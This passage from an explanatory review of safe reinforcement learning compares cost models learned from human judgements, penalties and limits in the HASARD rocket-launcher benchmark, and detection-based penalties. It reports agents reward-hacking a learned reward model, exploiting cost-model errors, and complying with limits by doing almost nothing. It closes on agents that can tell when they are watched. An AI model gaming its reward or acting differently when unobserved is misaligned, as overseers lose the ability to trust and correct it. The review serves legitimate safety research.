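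*ShieldVLA* (2026) changes the training instead. According to the paper, Lagrangian methods often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious, because they keep trading reward against cost. ShieldVLA trains a network to estimate from images whether the robot is in a region where it can stay safe. Training maximises reward inside that region and focuses on recovery near unsafe states.

Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, ShieldVLA's cumulative safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its task success rate was 0.13 higher. These are the developers' own figures, but the gain on both measures suggests that not all of SafeVLA's remaining harm was necessary to complete the tasks. ShieldVLA still incurred some safety cost, so its estimate of the safe region did not guarantee safety.

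Both kinds of training need a cost signal, which is harder to define in a kitchen than in an orchard with a beam. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts future costs with a model that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, and trains the robot under limits on those predicted costs. An accident that the video model fails to predict therefore does not count towards the limits.

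## Fifth view: the cost should be learned from human judgements

A penalty, a limit and a shield all need a definition of the harm. Harm is easy to define in the orchard because the simulator registers every hit. In a more complex world, a designer's list of harmful acts would probably miss some. On the fifth view, people should judge what agents do, and a neural network should learn from these judgements to predict how harmful new behaviour is. Supporters argue that people can recognise harm that they could not have defined beforehand.

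Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) show how long such a list can get in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*. They marked the morally significant events in 25 text adventure games, mostly from the 1980s. A team of students spent six months working through more than 400,000 lines of source code, and any new game would need its own list.

A learned cost still has to affect training somehow. The designer can subtract it from the reward, set a limit on it, or use it to rule out actions, so this view can be combined with the second or the fourth.

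### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to train a reward model is to show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. The network gives each one a score R, and a logistic formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose the network scores clip A at 2.0 and clip B at 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, it predicts that a person will prefer A with a probability of 0.82. Training minimises −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. This error is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. A choice of B also changes the scores more, because the gradient with respect to each score is proportional to the probability the network gave to the rejected clip, which is 0.82 if the person chose B and 0.18 if they chose A.

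This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A network trained only on comparisons can rank clips by harm, but its scores have an arbitrary zero point, so a designer cannot set a meaningful cost limit on them.

### Why a single score can hide harm

Suppose raters compare clips of the apple game by overall quality, and the fitted reward model adds 0.1 for each apple and subtracts 2 for shooting a bystander. A clip with 40 apples and one shooting scores 2.0, while a clip with 15 apples and no shooting scores 1.5. An agent trained on these scores will shoot a bystander whenever doing so gains it more than 20 apples. The reward model therefore contains a penalty of 20 apples per bystander, but nobody chose that number, and it is hard to find among the model's weights.

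If raters judge only how well the agent did its task, the score may contain no penalty for harm. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgements of language models' answers, helpfulness scores did not correlate significantly with safety labels.

### A separate model for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained two networks instead of one. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard method of training a language model against a reward model. The situation is a user's question and the action is the answer.

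Raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Raters agreed with one another in 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but in only 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

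The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings train a *cost model*, whose error has an extra term that pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the designer can set a limit on the average cost, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier as in the fourth view. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but they limited the average because a limit on each answer is hard to train for, so very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones.

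After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the answers as more helpful. Part of the improvement may come from new questions that researchers wrote from the second round on to provoke harmful answers. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 for one round, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and a finer search might have found a better fixed weight.

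### What the successors changed

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons are a poor basis for a cost model. When both answers are harmless, the rater still has to call one more harmful, which raises its cost. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so in their view the comparisons can outweigh the labels. This count is questionable because, in the formula Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes both answers' labels.

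Their examples are harder to answer. One reply told a user not to attempt social engineering because it is dangerous and unethical. The Safe RLHF cost model rated this refusal as unsafe, apparently because of the words in it. A cost model for an armed agent could make the same kind of mistake if it reacted to a raised weapon rather than to what the agent did with it.

Pandit and colleagues therefore trained their cost model only on labels of "safe" and "unsafe", and report about 92% agreement with human judgements. Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the cost signal and found it much less effective at reducing harm than their combined model. The two teams used different data and different penalties, so the disagreement is unresolved.

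The newer method also replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight on the excess over the limit:

maximise J(π) − λ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

Unlike an ordinary penalty, this formula does not penalise cost below the limit d. In the earlier example with three plans, no ordinary penalty led the agent to choose the limited attack, which gained 4 apples at a cost of 5. With a limit of 5, the formula ranks that plan above both others once λ exceeds 1.2. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough weight keeps the cost above the limit as small as the designer likes. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, for instance, a weight of 100 keeps this excess below about 0.1. The proof concerns the best policy and the cost model's own scores, so it does not cover harms that the cost model misses. In the developers' own tests, human judges preferred their model's answers to the alternatives' in about 60% of comparisons.

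Retraining a large model is expensive. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers, and pick the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. They find λ on a small set of sample questions by repeatedly halving the search interval, which works because average cost never rises as λ rises. The method balanced helpfulness and harm nearly as well as retrained models did, but the chosen λ may be wrong if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the sample.

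Chittepu and colleagues also list three variants that change the training instead. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the limit holds, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just its average, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the cost model and multiplier to models that also take images as input.

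### Judging harm before it happens

An agent that learns from judgements of its own behaviour has to do harm before anyone can object to it. This may not matter in a simulator, but a robot could injure somebody. The ReQueST method avoids the problem by having people judge imagined behaviour. Its inventors had tested it only in simple two-dimensional tasks. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tests it in a three-dimensional arena with three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

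Twenty contractors first explored the arena for 160 hours in total, with instructions to stay safe. The researchers used their 15,000 recordings to train a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts what the agent would see after a given series of actions. They then used this model to generate 500 videos of random behaviour. A contractor watched the videos and drew a curve for each, high when the agent approached an apple and negative when it came near the edge. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves.

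The researchers then searched for action sequences that the reward model rated especially high or low, and had a contractor judge 200 videos of them. Both rounds of judging took 10 hours. The finished agent predicts the reward for 128 possible action sequences, carries out the first 50 steps of the one with the highest prediction, and plans again.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and training it caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. All the falls during its training were mistakes by contractors who were exploring. The standard agent, which lost 1 point per fall, ate all three apples but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to, even in the easiest arena. With penalties of 5 or 10 points, it failed to learn the task, much as the Doom agent stopped shooting when its ammunition penalty was large.

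The experiment had no weapon, and a fall harms only the agent. The method would also be harder to apply to a gun, because it relies on states that are nearly unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where a safe state becomes unsafe almost instantly, as it does when someone pulls a trigger. Contractors who never shoot anyone would provide no recordings of what a hit does, so the dynamics model could not depict a hit reliably. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups, and the equivalent for a weapon might be shooting at dummies.

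### An artificial conscience for text games

Hendrycks and colleagues used Jiminy Cricket, their set of 25 annotated games, to test whether moral knowledge from outside the games could restrain an agent. Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3 and theft 2, and an unsuccessful attempt scores one point lower. The games' own rewards are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert playthroughs were immoral.

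The researchers used these labels only to measure the agent's behaviour, not to train it. The agent's "conscience" was a language model trained on human judgements of everyday situations. For each possible action, the model rated a short sentence such as "I shoot the butler". If the rating passed a threshold, the researchers subtracted 10 from the action's value. If shooting the butler has a value of 3 and opening the door has a value of 1, the correction lowers shooting to −7 and the agent opens the door. Researchers call this *policy shaping* because it changes the agent's choice without changing the reward.

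The agent's average immorality score per episode fell from 3.13 to 1.90, a drop of 39%. The paper's text also gives 64%, which does not match its table. Progress through the games hardly changed, at 3.64% compared with 3.68%. With the true labels in place of the conscience, immorality fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining harm came from the conscience's errors.

Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action worked less well. Immorality fell only to 2.15 with the learned conscience and to 1.26 with the true labels. The comparison favours policy shaping, however, because its correction of 10 practically bans an action and a penalty of 0.5 does not. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward penalty has the advantage of being able to take account of what the action led to. The learned conscience rated only the action's wording, so "pull the lever" received the same rating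 whatever the lever did.

These agents completed less than 4% of the available game on average, so the results provide little evidence about agents skilled enough to reach the points where harm brings the most reward.

### Game points against harm

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent picks from a list of actions, and labels show whether each action involves any of 13 kinds of violation, including killing, deception and theft. Other labels cover power-seeking and reductions in other characters' wellbeing.

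Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared two ways of restraining agents on ten of the games. Pan and colleagues' method adds a conscience during training, with a correction of action values like the one in Jiminy Cricket. The newer method takes an agent that has already trained on game points alone and steers it while it plays. A classifier rates each action for one kind of violation, and the agent chooses according to a weighted average:

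new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

In the results below, points are a percentage of those available, and a randomly playing agent's harm equals 100.

| Agent | Game points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Steered during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
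| Steered during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |

The points and total violations for the steered agents are averages over agents steered against different violations. The killing figure is for the agent steered against killing.

Steering at half weight reduced harm about as much as the conscience did, but the agent lost nearly half its points, compared with only 7% with the conscience. At full weight, killing fell to half the random level, but the agent ignored the game's goals and scored no better than chance. The main advantage of steering is that the agent doesn't need to be retrained. Steering can also increase harm. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered an agent that had a trained conscience towards killing at α = 0.8, its killing score rose to 163, which wiped out the effect of the conscience.

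Reducing one kind of harm can also come with more of another. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), the conscience in Pan and colleagues' experiments improved behaviour on ten measures but worsened it on deception, betrayal and trespassing. Mujtaba and colleagues found that less killing tended to go with more deception, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to a killing.

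A more recent method, from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), cut the violation rate in one MACHIAVELLI game from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. This suggests that the trade-off need not be so steep.

### Inferring a rule from shots that nobody takes

People also reveal their judgements by what they avoid. In *constraint inference*, the designer knows what skilled people are trying to achieve and looks for actions that would help them achieve it but that they never take. The best explanation may be that they are following a rule against those actions.

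Players' restraint is stronger evidence of a rule against attacking when they give up more by not attacking. In the apple example, an attack gained 7.5 apples. Suppose a skilled player with no such rule would attack 90% of the time. If three players with no rule each had the chance, the probability that none would attack is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If the attack gained so little that they would attack only half the time, the probability would be 1 in 8, and restraint would be weak evidence of a rule.

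The inference fails if the players don't shoot for another reason, such as poor aim. It can also leave unclear what the rule forbids. Players who never shot a rival beside an apple tree might have been following a rule against shooting people or one against damaging trees. Only a situation where the two rules require different actions would show which one they were following.

### Rare harms leave few labels

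The worst harms are often the rarest, so a network has few examples to learn from. In the ten MACHIAVELLI games, Mujtaba and colleagues counted about 100 actions labelled as killing and nearly 20,000 that were not. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of both. It then identified 94% of killings, but judging from its published scores, roughly nine in ten of the actions it flagged were not killings. They accept these false positives because they only make the agent more cautious, though that caution probably accounts for some of the lost points.

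Designers can also look for informative cases. Only about 10 of Rahtz and colleagues' 500 random videos showed the agent eating an apple, and an agent trained on the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" barely managed to eat one. The curves gave the network information about every moment, including the approach to an apple or an edge, so it could learn even from videos in which nothing decisive happened. For a weapon, raters could mark the moment when an agent begins to aim at a bystander, which will happen more often than a hit.

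### Judges miss what the screen does not show

A rater cannot object to an injury that happens behind a wall or after the clip ends. In Rahtz and colleagues' study, contractors judged 50-step clips shown from the agent's point of view. Imagined videos can also put hazards in the wrong place. In a version of the arena with red blocks that the agent must not touch, the dynamics model generated blocks in arbitrary places if none were visible at the start. The researchers solved this by starting the agent where it could see the blocks. A bystander hidden from the first image would cause the same problem, and on a street the researchers could not choose a starting point to avoid it.

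In a simulator, the designer can show raters a map of the whole scene, or have them label events in the source code, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Neither method helps with harm that people would not recognise even if they saw it. Rahtz and colleagues consider this risk reasonable for present tasks but expect it to grow as systems become more capable.

### Agents can exploit the model's errors

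The reward model in the apple arena was open to reward hacking. The contractors drew higher curves the closer the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues had to add a hand-written bonus of 100 points for eating the apple. The contractors had followed their instructions, and the error appeared only when an agent tried to maximise what they had drawn.

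The targeted videos in the second round of judging are meant to catch such errors early. A video that the reward model rates very highly shows how an agent would exploit the model, and a person can then give the video a low rating. Another defence is to train several cost models and use the highest of their estimates. If four of them rate a shot at 0.2 and the fifth at 2.0, the agent must treat the shot's cost as 2.0. This penalises uncertainty only where the models disagree, and all five could still miss a hit from behind a wall, as in the earlier example of the visible beam.

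Fresh judgements can correct shared errors of this kind. In each round, Dai and colleagues collected new ratings of the latest model's answers and trained new reward and cost models on them. Even so, the cost models from the second and third rounds misclassified the safety of about one answer in seven.

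## What tests with a simulated rocket launcher show about penalties and limits

Most experiments so far have each tested one view on its own tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, trained agents with penalties and with limits on the same six tasks, built on ViZDoom, a platform based on the game Doom. Each task has a single agent, and the simulator measures the harm, so the tests cover neither fines between agents nor costs learned from human judgements.

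### Shooting among bystanders

In the Collateral Damage task, the agent stands still with a rocket launcher while hostile and neutral units move about. It earns 1 point for each hostile unit it kills, and each neutral unit it kills adds 1 to the cost. A rocket takes time to arrive, so the agent has to aim at where its target will be. The blast is wide, and a neutral unit can walk into the blast area after the launch. The agent must judge all this from the game's first-person images.

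The task has three levels, and a harder level can have fewer but faster hostile units. The cost limit is an average of five deaths of neutral units per episode. Tomilin and colleagues set the limits by experiment to make each task difficult but leave some room for error, so the limit of five is not a judgement about how many deaths would be acceptable.

Each agent trained for 500 million steps on one level. The paper reports end-of-training averages over five runs with different random seeds. All the agents used versions of PPO, a standard learning algorithm. One version ignored the cost and another subtracted it from the reward with a weight of 1. Two others adjusted the weight during training to meet the limit, one with the ordinary Lagrangian method and one with the PID controller. The table gives points and neutral deaths per episode.

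| Training method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ignored | 78.6 points, 41.1 deaths | 53.6 points, 61.1 deaths | 34.9 points, 84.4 deaths |
| Penalty of weight 1 | 68.7 points, 24.0 deaths | 21.9 points, 8.2 deaths | 3.9 points, 1.4 deaths |
| Lagrangian | 29.1 points, 5.6 deaths | 18.9 points, 5.6 deaths | 12.2 points, 5.3 deaths |
| PID | 43.3 points, 5.0 deaths | 27.2 points, 5.1 deaths | 14.5 points, 5.0 deaths |

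At level 1, the penalty prevented 41% of the neutral deaths and lowered the score by only 13%, but the agent still killed almost five times as many neutral units as the limit allowed. At level 3, the agent hardly scored with the same penalty. The PID agent killed about five neutral units at every level.

### Too low at level 1, too early at level 3

The penalty agent's behaviour at level 1 fits the reward it trained on. After the penalty, it scored 68.7 − 24.0 = 44.7. The PID agent's behaviour would have scored 43.3 − 5.0 = 38.3, so the reward did not favour it. Under this reward, a rocket that kills two hostile units and one neutral unit still gains a point. The PID agent's behaviour would have scored higher only if the penalty per neutral death had exceeded 25.4/19.0, or about 1.34.

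A penalty weight of 1 does not seem to have been too high for level 3. A better policy existed under the same penalty, but training usually failed to find it. On the penalised reward, the PID agent's behaviour there would have scored 14.5 − 5.0 = 9.5, compared with 2.6 for the penalty agent and zero for an agent that never fires.

A likely reason is that careless shooting has a different value at each level. The agent that ignored the cost gives a rough estimate. At level 1 it killed 1.9 hostile units for every neutral one, so careless firing still gained points after a penalty of 1 per neutral unit killed. At level 3 it killed 2.4 neutral units for every hostile one, a net loss of 1.4 points per hostile unit killed. An agent that cannot yet time its rockets would therefore stop firing at level 3 before it has had enough practice.

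The explanation doesn't fit every task. In Volcanic Venture, where the agent collects items and should keep off lava, the agent that ignored the cost earned 51.6 points at a cost of 172.9 on level 1. The penalty agent still learned to collect 30.7 points at a cost of 5.4, presumably because stepping around lava is easier to discover than timing a rocket.

### An average that describes none of the agents

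*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the spread between runs, taken from archived results. The archive has three runs, not five, for almost every method and setting. Its averages match the published ones, so the original table is probably also based on three runs.

At level 3, the penalty agent's three runs had a mean score of 3.93 and a standard deviation of 5.56, which is about as large as it can be for three scores with that mean that cannot fall below zero. The figures fit one run that scored about 11.8 points and killed about four neutral units, and two runs that hardly fired. At level 2, the neutral deaths fit two runs with about 12 each and one with almost none. At level 1, all three runs fired and their scores were close together.

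No run produced the cautious, selective agent that the average of 3.9 points might suggest. Only one of the agents trained with the penalty fired at level 3. It stayed within the limit and scored nearly as well as the PID agents, so the penalty could work at that level, but the designer would have needed luck to get that result. The PID agents' scores at level 3 varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

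### Other weights and other limits

A single weight is a weak test of the second view, since a designer would normally try several. Tomilin and colleagues ran a separate comparison of four penalty weights. In Collateral Damage, the results were:

| Penalty per neutral death | Neutral deaths per episode |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.3 |
| 0.5 | 33.2 |
| 1 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 8.6 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the agent caused about as many deaths as the one that ignored the cost. None of the four penalties brought the deaths down to 5. A higher one might have, but it would be hard to choose from the table because the effect of doubling the penalty varied. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 prevented about a quarter of the remaining deaths, and doubling it from 1 to 2 prevented about two thirds.

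In Detonator's Dilemma, the agent has to blow up barrels without harming nearby neutral units. A penalty weight of 2 almost stopped it from acting. The same weight was still too low in Collateral Damage, so a designer could not safely choose a weight for one task based on results from the other.

As difficulty increased, the cost under a penalty of weight 1 also moved in opposite directions in the two tasks. In Detonator's Dilemma it rose from 8.5 at level 1 to 15.6 and then 19.8, while in Collateral Damage it fell from 24.0 to 1.4. The PID agents' average cost stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 in both tasks at every level. This is the strongest evidence in HASARD for limits, because it shows in trained agents, as the orchard example did in arithmetic, that the right penalty differs from one world to another.

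Tomilin and colleagues trained Lagrangian agents on level 1 with limits set at 50% and 150% of the standard ones (2.5 and 7.5 neutral deaths in Collateral Damage). The agents' costs stayed close to whichever limit applied, and stricter limits led to lower scores.

### Where the penalty did better

The results are less one-sided across the whole benchmark. In Precipice Plunge, the agent climbs down a cave and should avoid falls that hurt it. At level 1, the penalty agent earned 237.7 points at a cost of 0.7, while the PID agent earned 231.5 at a cost of 43.9. The PID agent was already below the task's cost limit of 50, so it had no incentive to reduce harm further. The penalty still applied below that limit, so the penalty agent kept reducing harm. Doing so gave up little reward, since even the agent that ignored the cost earned only 243.4.

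The advantage did not last. At level 2, the penalty agent's cost rose to 61.2, above the limit. At level 3, the penalty agent earned 15.4 points, while the PID agent earned 54.0.

The penalty also gave the best result at level 2 of Armament Burden, where the agent collects weapons and delivers them to a drop-off zone. Carrying too much adds to the cost and slows the agent down. The penalty agent earned 7.6 points at a cost of 6.2, and the PID agent earned 5.5 at a cost of 50.3. The agent that ignored the cost earned only 4.2, so carrying less helped the score too. The penalty agent's score again seems to be an average of very different runs, two with about 11.4 points and one with almost none.

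How often an agent stays within its limit is a poor measure of success. Over the 18 combinations of task and level, the penalty agent's average cost was within the limit in 11, the PID agent's in 9 and the ordinary Lagrangian agent's in 3. But in three of those 11, the penalty agent scored less than a tenth of a point, so it complied by doing almost nothing useful. When it exceeded the limit, its cost could reach nearly five times the limit.

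The PID agent never exceeded a limit by more than 5%. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as consistently meeting the constraints, which is true only if we ignore these small excesses. At level 1 of Collateral Damage, it exceeded the limit by 0.03 deaths, far less than the variation between runs. The ordinary Lagrangian agent usually exceeded limits by less than 15%, but its cost was almost twice the limit at level 3 of Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health vials and should leave decoys alone. These are good results if a designer can tolerate 5.2 deaths where the limit was 5. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to set the limit lower than the true requirement.

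### Differences among the limit methods

The method of enforcing a limit mattered as much as the decision to use one. In Collateral Damage, the PID agent scored about 50% higher than the ordinary Lagrangian agent at level 1, with slightly fewer neutral deaths, and it stayed ahead at the other two levels. Tomilin and colleagues say the Lagrangian agent had trouble meeting the limits because its multiplier is constantly adjusted, which makes the cost fluctuate. *Saute RL* had found no significant difference between the two methods on simpler robot tasks. The HASARD results give stronger support to Stooke and colleagues' PID controller, at least for tasks like this one.

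The method from *Saute RL* kept costs low on the simulated car but did poorly here. In Collateral Damage it averaged 7.1 deaths at level 1, above the limit, and scored only 2.7 points at level 3. In Precipice Plunge its cost at level 1 was 424, more than eight times the limit.

A method called P3O uses a fixed penalty but applies it only to cost above the limit, much like the formula that Pandit and colleagues later used for language models. In Collateral Damage, it did about as well as the PID controller, scoring 46.5 points with 6.0 deaths at level 1 and 13.6 points with 4.1 deaths at level 3. But in Precipice Plunge, where the limit was 50, its cost was between 176 and 429, depending on the level. P3O's guarantee holds only if the penalty's weight is large enough, and the weight used here was probably too low for that task.

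### When the consequences did the work

Armament Burden also tests the first view, because overloading slows the agent as well as adding to the cost. At level 1, the agent that ignored the cost earned 9.7 points and incurred a cost of 109, more than twice the limit. A newer limit method, which Yu and colleagues tested on the same task, earned 19.5 points at a cost of 12.8. Overloading therefore lowered the score, but an agent trained on the score alone still did not learn to avoid it.

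Tomilin and colleagues also built stricter versions of the tasks, in which any violation has immediate consequences. In the strict Armament Burden, an overloaded agent loses everything. Agents then learned to leave the heavy weapons where they were, without any cost signal. This result is the best support for the first view in HASARD. It also shows that the consequence must be easy to trace to its cause. Losing everything at once is easy to trace to one weapon too many, while a slower walk is hard to trace because it spreads a small loss over many steps.

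The ordinary version of Collateral Damage has no such consequence for the shooter. In that version, the agent that ignored the cost killed more neutral units at each level, although it killed fewer hostile ones.

Under zero tolerance, the penalty agent and the Lagrangian agent earned almost no reward. The update rule may be part of the reason for the Lagrangian agent's result. With a limit of zero, every violation raises the multiplier and safe behaviour never lowers it. The agent makes most of its mistakes early in training, and the resulting increase in the penalty lasts for the rest of training. The agent can then avoid further losses by doing nothing. In the standard tasks, the multiplier can fall, which gives an agent that has become too cautious another chance to explore.

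### Learning on easier levels first

Heatmaps of where a PID agent went during training in Remedy Rush show this recovery. The agent first wandered at random and bumped into walls, then learned a risky route that earned many points at a high cost. As the penalty took effect, the agent almost stopped moving, and later it found a way to collect vials within the limit. The agent had already learned how to earn points by the time the penalty became severe, whereas a fixed penalty applies in full from the first step.

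Tomilin and colleagues tried another way of putting skill first. They trained a PID agent for 100 million steps on each level in turn and compared it with one that spent all 300 million steps on level 3. In Collateral Damage at level 3, the agent that started on easier levels scored 15.3 points and the other scored 11.5, with similar numbers of neutral deaths (5.2 and 5.3). The agent that started on easier levels even did slightly better than PID agents trained on level 3 for 500 million steps.

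In Remedy Rush, the gain was larger, from 6.7 points to 18.8, although the cost also rose from 3.9 to 4.9. Level 3 of that game is mostly dark, and an agent that starts there moves only during brief periods of light. The other agent had learned on an easier level to look for night-vision goggles. In both games, then, some of the points that seemed to be lost to restraint were lost because the agent lacked a skill. The comparison did not include the fixed penalty, which would be worth testing, since in two of its three runs at level 3 of Collateral Damage the agent apparently never began firing regularly.

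Poor perception had a similar effect. When the researchers coloured every object in Armament Burden according to its type, the PID agent at level 2 earned 21% more reward at a similar cost. They did not repeat this test with the rocket launcher.

### A method that starts before the limit

Yu and colleagues tested their own method, which changes how the algorithm sets the multiplier. The algorithm recalculates the multiplier each round from the latest episodes instead of keeping a running total of past violations. It adds the average cost of these episodes to a second average that gives more weight to high-scoring episodes. If the sum exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises above zero. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would begin at half the limit, which is 2.5 neutral deaths in Collateral Damage.

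Its average cost was within the limit in all 18 settings. In Collateral Damage it compares with the PID controller and with a human player, whom Tomilin and colleagues had recorded over ten episodes, as follows:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 43.3 points, 5.0 deaths | 27.2 points, 5.1 deaths | 14.5 points, 5.0 deaths |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 44.0 points, 3.0 deaths | 31.1 points, 4.4 deaths | 17.6 points, 3.5 deaths |
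| Human player | 42.3 points, 4.1 deaths | 17.3 points, 3.1 deaths | 16.4 points, 5.0 deaths |

The new agent killed fewer neutral units than the PID agent at every level and scored higher, so some of the deaths that the PID agent caused within its limit were unnecessary. At levels 1 and 3, the new agent also killed fewer neutral units than the person and scored higher. At level 2, it scored far higher than the person but killed more neutral units. The developers ran these tests themselves and compared five new runs of their method with the three archived runs of each older method.

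Starting the penalty early is only part of the explanation. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run without going too fast. A version of the method that always began penalising at half the limit exceeded the limit in 24.8% of its training updates, compared with 6.7% for the full method and 38.7% for the ordinary Lagrangian method.

*CRAX* (2026), a newer and faster benchmark from HASARD's first author, compares seven methods for learning under safety constraints. None was best in every test, and learning to act safely from images alone remains largely unsolved.

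## Which event should carry the cost: the shot, the harm or being caught

In HASARD's rocket-launcher task, each neutral unit the agent killed added 1 to the cost. Tomilin and colleagues could have attached the cost to a different event, such as launching a rocket. The choice matters whether the cost is used as a penalty or a limit, because an agent learns to avoid only what the cost covers. A designer can attach the cost to firing, hitting a protected target, causing harm by any means, or causing harm that somebody detects.

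### Four places to attach a cost

| Event that carries the cost | What the agent learns to avoid | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Firing | Every shot, including harmless ones | Harm done without the weapon, and extra damage from a single shot |
| Hitting a protected target | Direct hits on the people or objects listed | Damage to anything not on the list, and indirect harm to what is on it |
| Harm by any route | Any action that causes the measured loss | Losses that the measure leaves out |
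| Detected harm | Harm where detection is likely | Harm that nobody detects |

A cost on firing is the easiest to learn from because it arrives in the same step as the shot. But an agent in the orchard would lose as many points for hitting a wall as for hitting a bystander, and none for keeping the bystander from the apples by standing in a gateway.

Penalizing only hits leaves harmless shots unpenalized, so the agent can learn to wait until the bystander has moved. However, the penalty comes well after the decision to fire. In BVR Gym, a missile lands 12 to 24 decisions after launch, so a penalty on impact counts for 79% to 89% of its full value at launch with a discount factor of 0.99, and only 8% to 28% with 0.9. A designer can avoid the delay by penalizing the expected harm at launch. If a shot has a 10% chance of hitting a bystander and a hit carries a penalty of 40, the agent loses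 4 points when it fires. This requires predicting where the missile will land, which a simulator can do by replaying the shot many times.

A list of protected targets can also cover less harm than it appears to. HASARD's cost counts deaths, so a neutral unit that survives a blast adds nothing to the cost.

A cost on harm by any route would cover the beam, the blocked gateway and anything else that reduces the bystander's apples. Measuring that reduction requires a *baseline*, a description of what would have happened otherwise. In the apple example, each agent collected 0.5 apples a step while both were present. Suppose the rival, too, would collect 1.0 if it were alone. Then even a peaceful agent takes 0.5 apples a step from the rival, compared with a world where the agent does nothing. If the agent loses a point for each of those apples, it gains nothing by eating. A designer who wants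 to forbid shooting but permit ordinary competition has to choose peaceful harvesting as the baseline, and that choice depends on a judgement about which losses count as harm.

### Penalties that apply only some of the time

Outside a simulator, and in simulators that rely on human raters, some harm goes unnoticed. In the apple example, an attack gained 7.5 apples over two shots, so the break-even penalty was 3.75 per shot. If the designer detects and penalises only a quarter of shots, chosen at random, the penalty has to exceed 15, because the agent loses only a quarter of it per shot on average. With a penalty of 12, the agent would expect to lose 6 points per attack and still come out 1.5 ahead.

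Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied this arithmetic to human offenders. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the average value the person places on the possible outcomes) exceeds that of any other use of the same time. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the fine, q for the probability of conviction and U for utility:

expected utility = q U(Y − f) + (1 − q) U(Y)

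If utility rises in direct proportion to income, this equals Y − qf. Only the product of probability and fine then matters, so doubling the fine makes up for halving the probability.

Becker shows that this exchange works only for risk-neutral people. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to a larger fine, and someone who likes it responds more to a higher probability of conviction. Experienced judges tend to believe that the probability has more effect, which in his model would mean that offenders like risk.

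An agent trained to maximise its average return is neutral towards risk in points, so it fits the simple version of the rule better than people do. Becker concluded that when offenders are risk-neutral, society does best with a tiny probability of conviction and an enormous fine, because catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine need not be. By the same reasoning, the orchard's designer could have people check one shot in 100 and set the penalty above 375.

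That works in theory, but the agent has to learn the average from experience. It has a 61% chance of firing 50 shots without a single penalty. Even after 1,000 shots, its estimate of the average penalty would typically be off by about 1.2 points, nearly a third of the true 3.75. With a penalty of 15 on a quarter of shots, the typical error would be 0.2. Very large penalties can also swamp the other rewards. Some training set-ups divide every reward by the largest one possible in a single step, which would make an apple worth less than 0.003.

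Becker's rule has another condition that matters more for simulated agents. The offender must be unable to tell which offences will lead to punishment.

### When the agent can see whether anyone is watching

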